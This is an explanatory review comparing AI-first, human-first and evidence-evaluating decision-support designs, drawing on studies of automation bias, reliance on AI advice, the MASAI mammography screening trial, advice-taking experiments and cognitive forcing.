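# AI-first, human-first and evidence-evaluating decision support compared

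## Three ways to combine a person's judgement with an AI's

AI decision support is software that helps a person choose between possible answers but leaves the final choice to them. Doctors use it to read scans, lenders to assess loan applications, and judges to decide on bail. The software usually contains a model, trained on past cases, that estimates how likely each answer is in the current case. Researchers have concentrated on three designs for how the person receives that estimate.

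In the AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's recommendation (a single answer, label or probability) before or while forming a judgement. In the human-first workflow, the person records a provisional judgement, then sees the recommendation and may revise. In the evidence-evaluating workflow, the AI gives evidence for and against the options the person is considering and need not recommend any of them. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares the three in roughly these terms. AI-first is also called "one-step" or "concurrent", human-first "two-step" or "sequential", and evidence-evaluating "evaluative AI" or "hypothesis-driven" support.

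### One mole under each design

A patient shows her doctor a dark mole on her back that has changed over the past few months. The doctor photographs it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for examining skin. She considers three hypotheses, or possible diagnoses: melanoma, a cancer that can spread and kill; a naevus, an ordinary benign mole; and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. The patient and her numbers are fictional, but the screens below are based on tools that researchers have built.

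In the AI-first workflow, the doctor sees the AI's proposed answer, "naevus, 78 per cent", next to the photograph as soon as she opens it, and she either accepts or overrides that answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, built a screen of this kind for 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. The screen listed 33 possible findings, showed an AI tool's confidence in each, and marked those rated at 60 per cent or more with a red triangle. The tool was an ensemble of eight neural networks.

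Under the human-first workflow, the doctor opens the same photograph without any AI output and enters "melanoma, 60 per cent". The AI's answer, "naevus, 78 per cent", then appears, and she must decide whether to keep her answer or change it. In Fogliato and colleagues' version, the confidence figures and red triangles stayed hidden until the radiologist had made an initial review and clicked a button. The doctor now knows that she and the AI disagree. The AI-first screen does not provide this information, because if she had seen "naevus" first, she might never have formed a separate view.

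The evidence-evaluating screen lists the three diagnoses without probabilities. When the doctor selects melanoma, the tool shows the features it has found in the photograph and a score for each. Irregular pigmentation and a blue-whitish veil count in favour, while regular dots and globules count against. She selects naevus and sees the same features with different scores, then does the same for basal cell carcinoma and makes her diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes EvaSkan, a working web application of this type. The user uploads a skin image, picks one of seven diagnoses and receives scored evidence for and against it. The application illustrates each feature with five training images that contain it.

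The doctor has more to do in this design, because she has to judge the evidence as well as the mole. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a skin image, which may carry a high statistical score but has no bearing on the diagnosis, so a clinician should give it no weight. Their formula also shows that if all the diagnoses were equally likely at the outset, the model's prediction is the one with the highest total score. A doctor can therefore work out the prediction by adding up the columns, even though it isn't shown on the screen.

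### Timing and content

"AI-first" and "human-first" describe when the AI's output appears, while "evidence-evaluating" describes what the output contains. Evidence-evaluating tools can therefore differ in timing. Miller (2023) proposed the framework in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and sketched a skin-lesion screen that begins by narrowing seven diagnoses to three likely ones, which it prints in bold. The AI has therefore influenced the doctor before she has named any diagnosis. EvaSkan, another evidence-evaluating tool, offers all seven and waits for the user to pick.

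Once the two choices are separate, mixed designs are easy to construct. The table applies them to the mole.

| When the AI's output appears | One answer | Evidence on several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctor has judged | "Naevus, 78 per cent" stands beside the photograph (AI-first) | The screen narrows the list to likely diagnoses and offers evidence on each (Miller's sketch) |
| After the doctor has recorded a diagnosis | The doctor enters "melanoma", then sees "naevus, 78 per cent" (human-first) | The doctor enters "melanoma", then sees the evidence on all three diagnoses and may revise |
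| When the doctor asks | A button reveals "naevus, 78 per cent" | The doctor picks a diagnosis and requests the evidence on it (EvaSkan) |

Some designs don't fit neatly into any of the three approaches. One condition in Le and colleagues' experiments showed people the evidence behind the AI's answer but hid the answer. Delaying a recommendation or making people request it, a technique known as cognitive forcing, changes when they see the recommendation but not its content. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) presents a skin-cancer prototype in which the AI extracts evidence and proposes hypotheses, then revises those hypotheses when the user corrects the evidence. The user can also add hypotheses that the AI left out.

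Researchers have studied the AI-first pattern much more than the other two. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a systematic review of 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023, counted 131 distinct sequences of interaction between people and AI. The AI-first pattern occurred in 67 of them and the human-first pattern in 28. Only 16 gave people secondary information that did not itself answer the question, and some of that information, such as a bare risk category, was not evidence for or against hypotheses. In healthcare, the AI-first pattern occurred 14 times and the human-first pattern 4 times.

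If one group of doctors in an experiment sees the AI's recommendation at the start and another requests evidence after choosing a hypothesis, the groups differ in both when they get help and what help they get. Either difference could explain a gap in their results.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and their causes

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a doctor sends a patient with a melanoma home after the AI labels it a naevus (a benign mole). Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as when a doctor cuts out a naevus that the AI identified correctly. Under-reliance can be just as dangerous when the AI has found a real disease. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor whose rejection of an accurate AI diagnosis could lead to preventable deaths.

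Those two terms describe outcomes, and anchoring and automation bias are tendencies that help to produce them. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first answer one has seen or formed. For example, a doctor who has read "naevus, 78 per cent" might notice the mole's ragged edge but raise her estimate of melanoma by less than the edge warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when the doctor reads "naevus" and never examines the edge. The same bias may lead her to overlook a second mole because the software did not flag it.

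Anchoring can also affect the human-first workflow, where a person's provisional judgement may replace the AI's as the anchor. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the human-first design in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. For example, a doctor who has entered "melanoma" may stick with it when the AI correctly suggests "naevus". Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that order matters in this way. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they came first and were negative, and had much weaker effects when people had already read the reviews.

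In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI algorithm's estimates in view. The AI improved performance overall. It also produced an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, which counts the cases where an expert had been right alone but then followed inaccurate AI guidance. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final figures nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. No expert did a second reading without the AI, so some of the changes from right to wrong may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

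Over-reliance is harder to measure than to define. Suppose the doctor would have called the melanoma a naevus without help, and the AI also calls it a naevus. She has accepted a wrong answer, but the AI did not cause her error. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when the person starts out right, receives wrong advice and changes her answer. It draws no conclusion about reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the broad definition and ten used a stricter one based on the person's initial answer.

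The stricter definition requires a provisional judgement from the person, which is largely why 20 of those 22 experiments used a human-first procedure. It cannot apply to a pure AI-first workflow, where no such judgement exists. Comparing the designs therefore requires the broad definition, but even that fits the evidence-evaluating workflow poorly, because the screen shows no answer to accept. Researchers usually compare the person's choice with the model's hidden prediction instead.

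### What overall accuracy can hide

Many experiments report only the share of final decisions that were correct. Two designs can have the same share but lead to different kinds of error. Suppose doctors decide whether to remove each of 100 moles, and the AI advising them is right on 80. With design A, they accept 12 of its 20 wrong answers and override 4 of its 80 right ones. With design B, they accept 4 of the wrong answers and override 12 of the right ones. Either way, they make 16 errors and score 84 per cent. But over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 60 per cent with A and 20 per cent with B. Under-reliance, the share of right answers overridden, is 5 per cent with A and 15 per cent with B.

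The two results may differ greatly for patients. If the AI's wrong answers were mostly melanomas that it labelled harmless, design A has missed up to 12 cancers and design B about 4. If the answers overridden in design B were mostly correct advice to leave a mole alone, that design has led to a dozen unnecessary small operations. With other kinds of AI error, design A could be better for patients, so the accuracy figure is not enough to determine which design is better.

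How often people follow the AI is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a person who follows an AI two-thirds of the time, when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. Her final accuracy is 100 per cent if she overrides exactly the wrong answers, but 33.3 per cent if she overrides only right ones.

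Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that when an AI is right more often than not, a design can raise accuracy merely by making people agree with the AI more often. Suppose a doctor accepts advice at random from the AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. If she accepts 70 per cent of its advice, she is right 62 per cent of the time, and if she accepts 90 per cent, she is right 74 per cent of the time. Her accuracy rises by 12 points although her judgement has not improved, and she is still less accurate than the AI alone.

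*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI in the roles of recommender, analyst and devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and the recommender did the reverse. The analyst reduced both, but only when the AI performed poorly.

### Accountability and the individual case

The design of the screen matters because the AI is sometimes wrong, so the doctor can't simply copy its answer. A model can be more accurate than the doctor on average and still misdiagnose a particular mole. The models that generate evidence for EvaSkan reached average F1 scores, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, of about 73 to 81 per cent on a test set of 140 images. A tool of that quality will favour the wrong diagnosis for a fair number of patients. Nor does a more accurate AI automatically lead to better final decisions. Fogliato and colleagues' AI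 outperformed the radiologists, but showing its output at the start brought only marginal gains because the radiologists also followed its mistakes.

In high-stakes fields, as Schoeffer and colleagues describe them, the human expert can override the AI and bears responsibility for the final decision. This assumes that the expert, such as a doctor, can recognise a wrong answer, and the workflow affects whether she gets a fair chance to do so. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which whether assistance improves or degrades decisions depends on the structure of the interaction as well as the AI's accuracy. In that model, if AI continues to improve and people do not get better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI alone eventually becomes the preferred option.

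## The case for showing the AI's recommendation first

Supporters of the AI-first workflow first argue that it can improve accuracy. If the AI is right more often than the doctor, she makes an avoidable error each time she ignores a correct recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared an AI that reads chest X-rays with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, so most would have come closer to an expert panel's verdict by copying it.

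On average, having more evidence can't worsen the decisions of someone who weighs it correctly, and she reaches the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. Recording a provisional judgement and then returning to the case therefore wastes her effort. Under the AI-first workflow, she examines the mole once, with the photograph, the patient's history and the AI's estimate all in front of her.

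The AI's output can also direct a radiologist's attention. A mammogram (a breast X-ray) may contain a cancer only a few millimetres wide, and a mark on the image shows her where to look. This help is especially relevant to screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain in several countries. Requiring radiologists to make a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's output would add a step to every reading.

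It is less clear that AI output makes each reading faster. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study took about 4 per cent longer with AI predictions than without them. An AI-first workflow may still be quicker than a human-first one, but the 4 per cent figure is not a comparison of the two.

### The MASAI screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested something close to this design in routine care. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women at four Swedish sites entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a cancer risk score from 1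 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 9 or below, and two read those scoring 10, about 7 per cent of the total.

The sixteen radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but hid these marks until the radiologist switched them on. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading. The score was therefore AI-first, while the marks were closer to human-first, although nobody had to record a provisional judgement before seeing them.

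Hernström and colleagues intended the score to influence the radiologists, and call this a "beneficial bias". They meant low scores to discourage false alarms where cancer is rare, and high scores to discourage misses where it is more common. The radiologists had instructions to recall for further tests all women in the top 1 per cent of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9 per cent of that group. They had good reason to be selective, because even if every cancer found in the AI group had scored 10, more than nine in ten of the women with that score would have had no detected cancer.

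Hernström and colleagues reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. The number of readings fell by 44.2 per cent, from 109,692 to 61,248, because the study used the AI's score to assign most examinations to one reader instead of two. This reduction doesn't show that radiologists read faster with AI.

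The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that missed them and the next one due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that the rate with AI be no more than 20 per cent higher. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

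Those rates amount to about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 76 more cancers found at screening. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may still help the women, and most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

MASAI supports the combination of triage, early scores and late marks over double reading without AI. It had no group in which radiologists recorded a judgement before seeing the score, so it can't show whether early display helped. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29 per cent rise in detection with rises of 4 to 5 per cent in two earlier studies, one Swedish and one Hungarian, that used AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, read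 without seeing the AI's results. A later conference considered the high-scoring examinations. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the way MASAI integrated AI may explain its larger gain, but note that the studies used different software.

### Automation bias

The main objection to the AI-first workflow is that it encourages automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The researchers chose a category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

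| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare different mammograms, so it's unclear how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult ones without a suggestion. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the supposed AI seem more reliable than it was.

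*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, July 2026) describes a small pilot in which a University of Nottingham team compared mammogram reading with and without a real AI tool. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had flagged. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less intently.

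The drawback of directing attention to whatever the AI has flagged is that a cancer without a mark gets less scrutiny. But readers did better with AI on the cases it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent without it.

The same problem arises outside medicine. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise that credits effort instead of talent, for example, counts as effective. GPT-4, a large language model, supplied the labels, and four were wrong in each set of 20 items. Participants also judged a set without AI, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the wrong labels from the difficulty of the items.

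On the four items in each set of 20 that the AI got wrong, lay people's error rate rose from 53.6 per cent without help to 75.5 per cent with the AI's label, which added just under one error. On the 16 items that the AI got right, their error rate fell from 22.3 to 13.4 per cent, which removed about 1.4 errors. Their overall accuracy therefore rose only from 71.4 to 74.2 per cent, while the AI alone scored 80 per cent.

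Tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than lay people did, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy rose from 69.6 to 70.3 per cent. If the AI made more errors and people's reactions stayed the same, the label would stop helping tutors at an error rate of about 24 per cent and lay people at about 29 per cent. The case for the AI-first workflow therefore depends on how often the AI errs and who is using it.

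### When doctors give the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not significantly improve their assessments on average, although their estimates moved towards the AI's. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without the AI's probability for each condition. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays. It scored 0.85 on a measure of how well it separated patients with a condition from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best possible combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own assessments would have scored 0.88.

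To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log odds of disease = *b* × weight of evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. For a radiologist who combined the sources correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

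Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, and independent evidence from the AI is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Her estimate should rise to about 71 per cent. With the fitted weights, it rises only to 35 per cent.

Such caution can't by itself make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake. She treated the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition appears in one X-ray in ten, and a shadow leads her to put its probability at 50 per cent. The AI's prediction is 30 per cent. She raises her estimate, because 30 is above the base rate of 10 per cent and so looks like further evidence of disease. But if the AI has responded to the same shadow and still reached only 30, she should probably lower her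 estimate.

The results fit this account. AI predictions improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with AI on average. Distrust doesn't explain the result well, because only 16 per cent of Agarwal and colleagues' participants thought the AI was inaccurate. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* does, however, include a senior radiologist's observation that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software.

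Radiologists who give the AI too little weight on average can discount good advice and still let a bad prediction change a correct diagnosis. The experiment confirms, as supporters of the AI-first workflow argue, that useful information goes to waste, but it also shows that displaying the recommendation isn't enough to prevent that.

### Adding an explanation

The usual remedy is to attach an explanation to the recommendation. If the screen shows "naevus, 78 per cent" and lists regular dots and uniform colour as the reasons, the doctor can check those features. In principle, she will accept sound reasoning and reject the rest.

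Explanations often make people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found this pattern in sentiment analysis and logical reasoning tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). This is probably because the software writes its explanation to support the answer it has already given, so people see reasons for a wrong answer and none against it. Miller would address this problem by dropping the recommendation.

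Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off with GPT-4's written reasoning. When they added it to the label, tutors' over-reliance rose from 66.0 to 75.0 per cent, while their under-reliance fell from 20.6 to 15.6 per cent. Lay people's over-reliance also rose and their under-reliance also fell, but by less. Accuracy did not change significantly, and the time per item rose from about 6 or 7 seconds to 10 to 12. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise had no significant effect on either kind of reliance.

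Some explanations may work better than others. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. An explanation's effect may depend largely on whether it gives people something they can check themselves, such as a feature in an image, or only an argument that sounds plausible.

### Training, displayed confidence and selective display

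Defenders of the AI-first workflow reply that better implementation can limit these harms. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch himself proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

The evidence on training is encouraging but indirect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation held steady. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar gap among nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3 per cent of scans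 as unremarkable, down from 63.3 per cent, while very experienced readers' share did not change.

Both results concern skill in reading images, which takes years to acquire, and neither tests a course on how to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues did give participants such instruction, with a video, 50 examples of the AI's output and a comprehension test they had to pass, but the participants still combined the AI's predictions badly with their own readings. The researchers cite later work suggesting that radiologists gain more from AI when they judge their own ability accurately, which is a more specific target for training.

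Showing the AI's confidence has had mixed results. In one promising example from the Nottingham pilot, six of the ten readers marked a normal mammogram for recall without AI. The AI also flagged it, but with suspicion scores of only 10 and 35 per cent, and just two readers marked it on the second reading. The low scores may have reassured them. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also saw probabilities, and the uncertain ones misled them. A doctor who sees a figure of 40 per cent knows that the AI is unsure, but not how far to change her own estimate.

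That finding is an argument for selective display, in which the AI shows its recommendation only when doing so is likely to help. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best allocation of cases, including the cost of radiologists' time. Their calculation gave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Many more cases would go to assisted radiologists if they learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly. The researchers did not test the policy in a clinic, where doctors might draw conclusions from the absence of a recommendation. The Nottingham readers looked less closely at cancers the AI had not marked, so a system that withholds uncertain predictions would have to make clear that a missing prediction does not mean the patient is healthy.

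## The case for asking the person to judge first

The main argument for the human-first workflow is that it keeps the doctor's judgement independent of the AI's. If she enters "melanoma" before seeing the AI's output, her answer depends only on the mole and what she knows about the patient. When she and the AI make different mistakes, comparing their answers can help correct them. If the AI's answer has already influenced hers, the two will share more mistakes, and comparing them will reveal fewer.

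Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, treat a numerical estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging several estimates reduces the random error but leaves any bias they share. Suppose a pathologist and an AI each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Both are unbiased and equally good, with error variance s² (the average squared error). The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if one's error gives no clue to the other's and 1 if they always err together. The variance of their average is then

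(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

If each opinion is typically off by 10 percentage points, s² is 100. When their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the average has a variance of 50 and a typical error of about 7 points. When r = 0.8, the variance is 90 and the typical error is about 9.5 points, so adding the second opinion reduces the error by only about half a point.

Independence matters even more when the person is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the pathologist is typically off by 20 points and the AI by 10. If their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the best combination gives her estimate a fifth of the weight and has a typical error of about 9 points, slightly better than the AI alone. A plain average has a typical error of about 11 points, which is worse than the AI alone. If r reaches 0.5, the best weight for her estimate is zero.

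Real estimates usually share some error. People in Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiments guessed the calories in various foods, and a single guess was off by 91.2 calories on average. Averaging two guesses reduced the error to 74.1 calories, and averaging six reduced it to 55.2. If the guesses had been unbiased and their errors independent, averaging two would have reduced the error to roughly 65.

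### How seeing the AI first can raise the correlation

A doctor and an AI that examine the same photograph will share some errors whichever judges first, because a blurred edge can mislead both. Showing the doctor the AI's answer first can make their errors more correlated, partly because she may anchor on it. If their errors were independent and she then moved her estimate 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's, the correlation would rise from 0 to about 0.39. If she moved it halfway, the correlation would be about 0.71.

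Shifting toward the AI's answer isn't harmful in itself. A doctor who forms her own view and then moves halfway to the AI's has averaged the two, which she could do in either workflow. The greater danger is that she never forms her own view, because the AI's answer changes where she looks and what she looks for. Averaging can't recover evidence she didn't collect. The argument for the human-first workflow therefore rests largely on the claim that seeing the AI's answer changes how people examine a case.

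This claim has some indirect support. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often than those who saw it at the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. This is consistent with a lower correlation, r, between the radiologists' errors and the AI's, but agreement also includes cases that both got right, so it does not measure r.

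*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who judged before receiving advice with people who received it first. The advice-first group adjusted away from the advice and gave fewer estimates close to it, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. People who judged first were still more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, according to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

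### Judge-advisor experiments

The human-first workflow resembles a procedure that psychologists had long used to study advice. Liberman (2011) traces the background to early studies in which people estimated quantities such as the temperature of a room or the number of jelly beans in a jar. The average of many estimates had a smaller error than the typical individual. Later researchers asked whether individuals make use of this when they receive advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person, the judge, gives an initial estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers measure the advisor's influence as the weight of advice:

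weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The weight of advice is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and finishes at 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.38. They report that the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. The best weight is 0.5 if the advisor is as good as the judge, and usually higher if the advisor is a more accurate AI.

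People who already have their own answer tend to discount advice, and how much accuracy they lose depends on how they discount it. Suppose the judge's estimate and the advice are independent and each has a variance of s². If she always gives the advice a weight of 0.25, the variance of her final estimate is 0.625s². A plain average would reduce it to 0.5s², so she gets three-quarters of the improvement that averaging would give her. If she instead ignores the advice three times out of four and adopts it completely the fourth time, with no skill in choosing when, her average weight is still 0.25. But each final answer is then one person's unaided estimate, so the variance stays at s².

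People sometimes decline advice, sometimes adopt it and sometimes compromise, and Himmelstein and Budescu model each decision as a choice among these three responses. Asking the person to judge first keeps their first estimate independent of the AI, but they lose much of the benefit if they then ignore the AI.

### Risk assessment with lay people

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether the human-first order improves decisions made with an algorithm. They recruited lay people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. One group of 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a criminal defendant, if released before trial, would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Another 732 participants estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real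 cases with known outcomes.

The AI in each setting was a risk assessment model trained on past cases. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not, the pretrial model would assign the higher risk to the one who broke them about 66 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the loan model was about 71 per cent, so both models made many errors.

Participants were split into six groups. A control group had no risk assessment, and a second group saw the assessment's figure next to the case from the start. The "update" group made a prediction, saw the figure and predicted again, which is the human-first workflow. Of the other three groups, one saw the figure already filled in as their answer, one received an explanation with it, and one learned the true outcome after each prediction.

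The table gives the average Brier score, which is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. Green and Chen reported 1 minus this score.

| Prediction | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk assessment | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| People who saw it from the start | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Update group, first prediction | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Update group, final prediction | 0.218 | 0.187 |
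| Risk assessment alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

The update group made the best final predictions in both settings, but their advantage over people who saw the figure from the start was very small, though statistically significant. No group predicted as well as the risk assessment alone. Unaided participants in the pretrial setting scored 0.250, the same as someone who answered "50 per cent" every time, so they had plenty of room to improve.

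The update group's first predictions were almost as good as those of people who were shown the risk assessment's figure before predicting. Green and Chen suggest that participants learned from seeing its figures on earlier cases. This learning is another benefit of the human-first workflow, but it weakens the argument from independence. A person who learns to judge as the model does may also learn its mistakes, so r may rise even though she answers first on every case.

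Green and Chen also found that groups whose members more often entered the model's exact figure tended to score better. The update condition may therefore have helped partly by making people more willing to accept the model's figures. It did not teach them when to accept them, since participants in that condition did not rely more on the model when its predictions were better.

The human-first order reduced one racial disparity. In every condition, participants tended to predict higher risks than the model for black defendants and lower risks for white ones. The gap between these deviations was 2.3 percentage points among people who saw the model's prediction from the start and 0.6 points in the update group, who made their own prediction first.

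Participants gave probabilities, so the experiment has no simple rate of over-reliance. Calculating one requires a task in which the AI's answer is plainly right or wrong.

### Cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used such a task to test whether cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance on AI. Doctors already use similar techniques without AI, such as checklists, a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. The researchers argued that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general view of how competent it is and use that to decide how much to follow it.

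The experiment included 199 lay people recruited on Mechanical Turk. They looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The AI was a simulation that identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates.

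Participants used two designs each, answering 12 scored questions with each one. Some had no AI. In the two AI-first designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and one design also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
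- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Only the update design required a provisional judgement. The researchers expected people in the wait design to form a hypothesis during the delay, but nobody had to record one. The table combines the results for each type of design.

| Measure | No AI | AI-first | Cognitive forcing |
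|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient (over-reliance) | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best ingredient and replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently", out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex", out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

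Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI from 64 to 48 per cent when people chose which ingredient to remove. Some harm remained, because people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall performance was about the same with cognitive forcing as with the AI-first designs.

If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they must have done worse when it was right. The averages in the table imply that, when the AI was right, the share of questions on which people removed the right ingredient fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small rise in under-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. If the AI had erred more often and people had reacted the same way, the results would have favoured cognitive forcing.

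The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they use the AI's answer, but it does not show that recording a provisional judgement works better than a delay or a button.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the AI-first ones and rated them slightly lower for preference and trust, although the rating differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people performed best on the AI's wrong answers with the systems they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends the technique to AI-assisted writing and cautions that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

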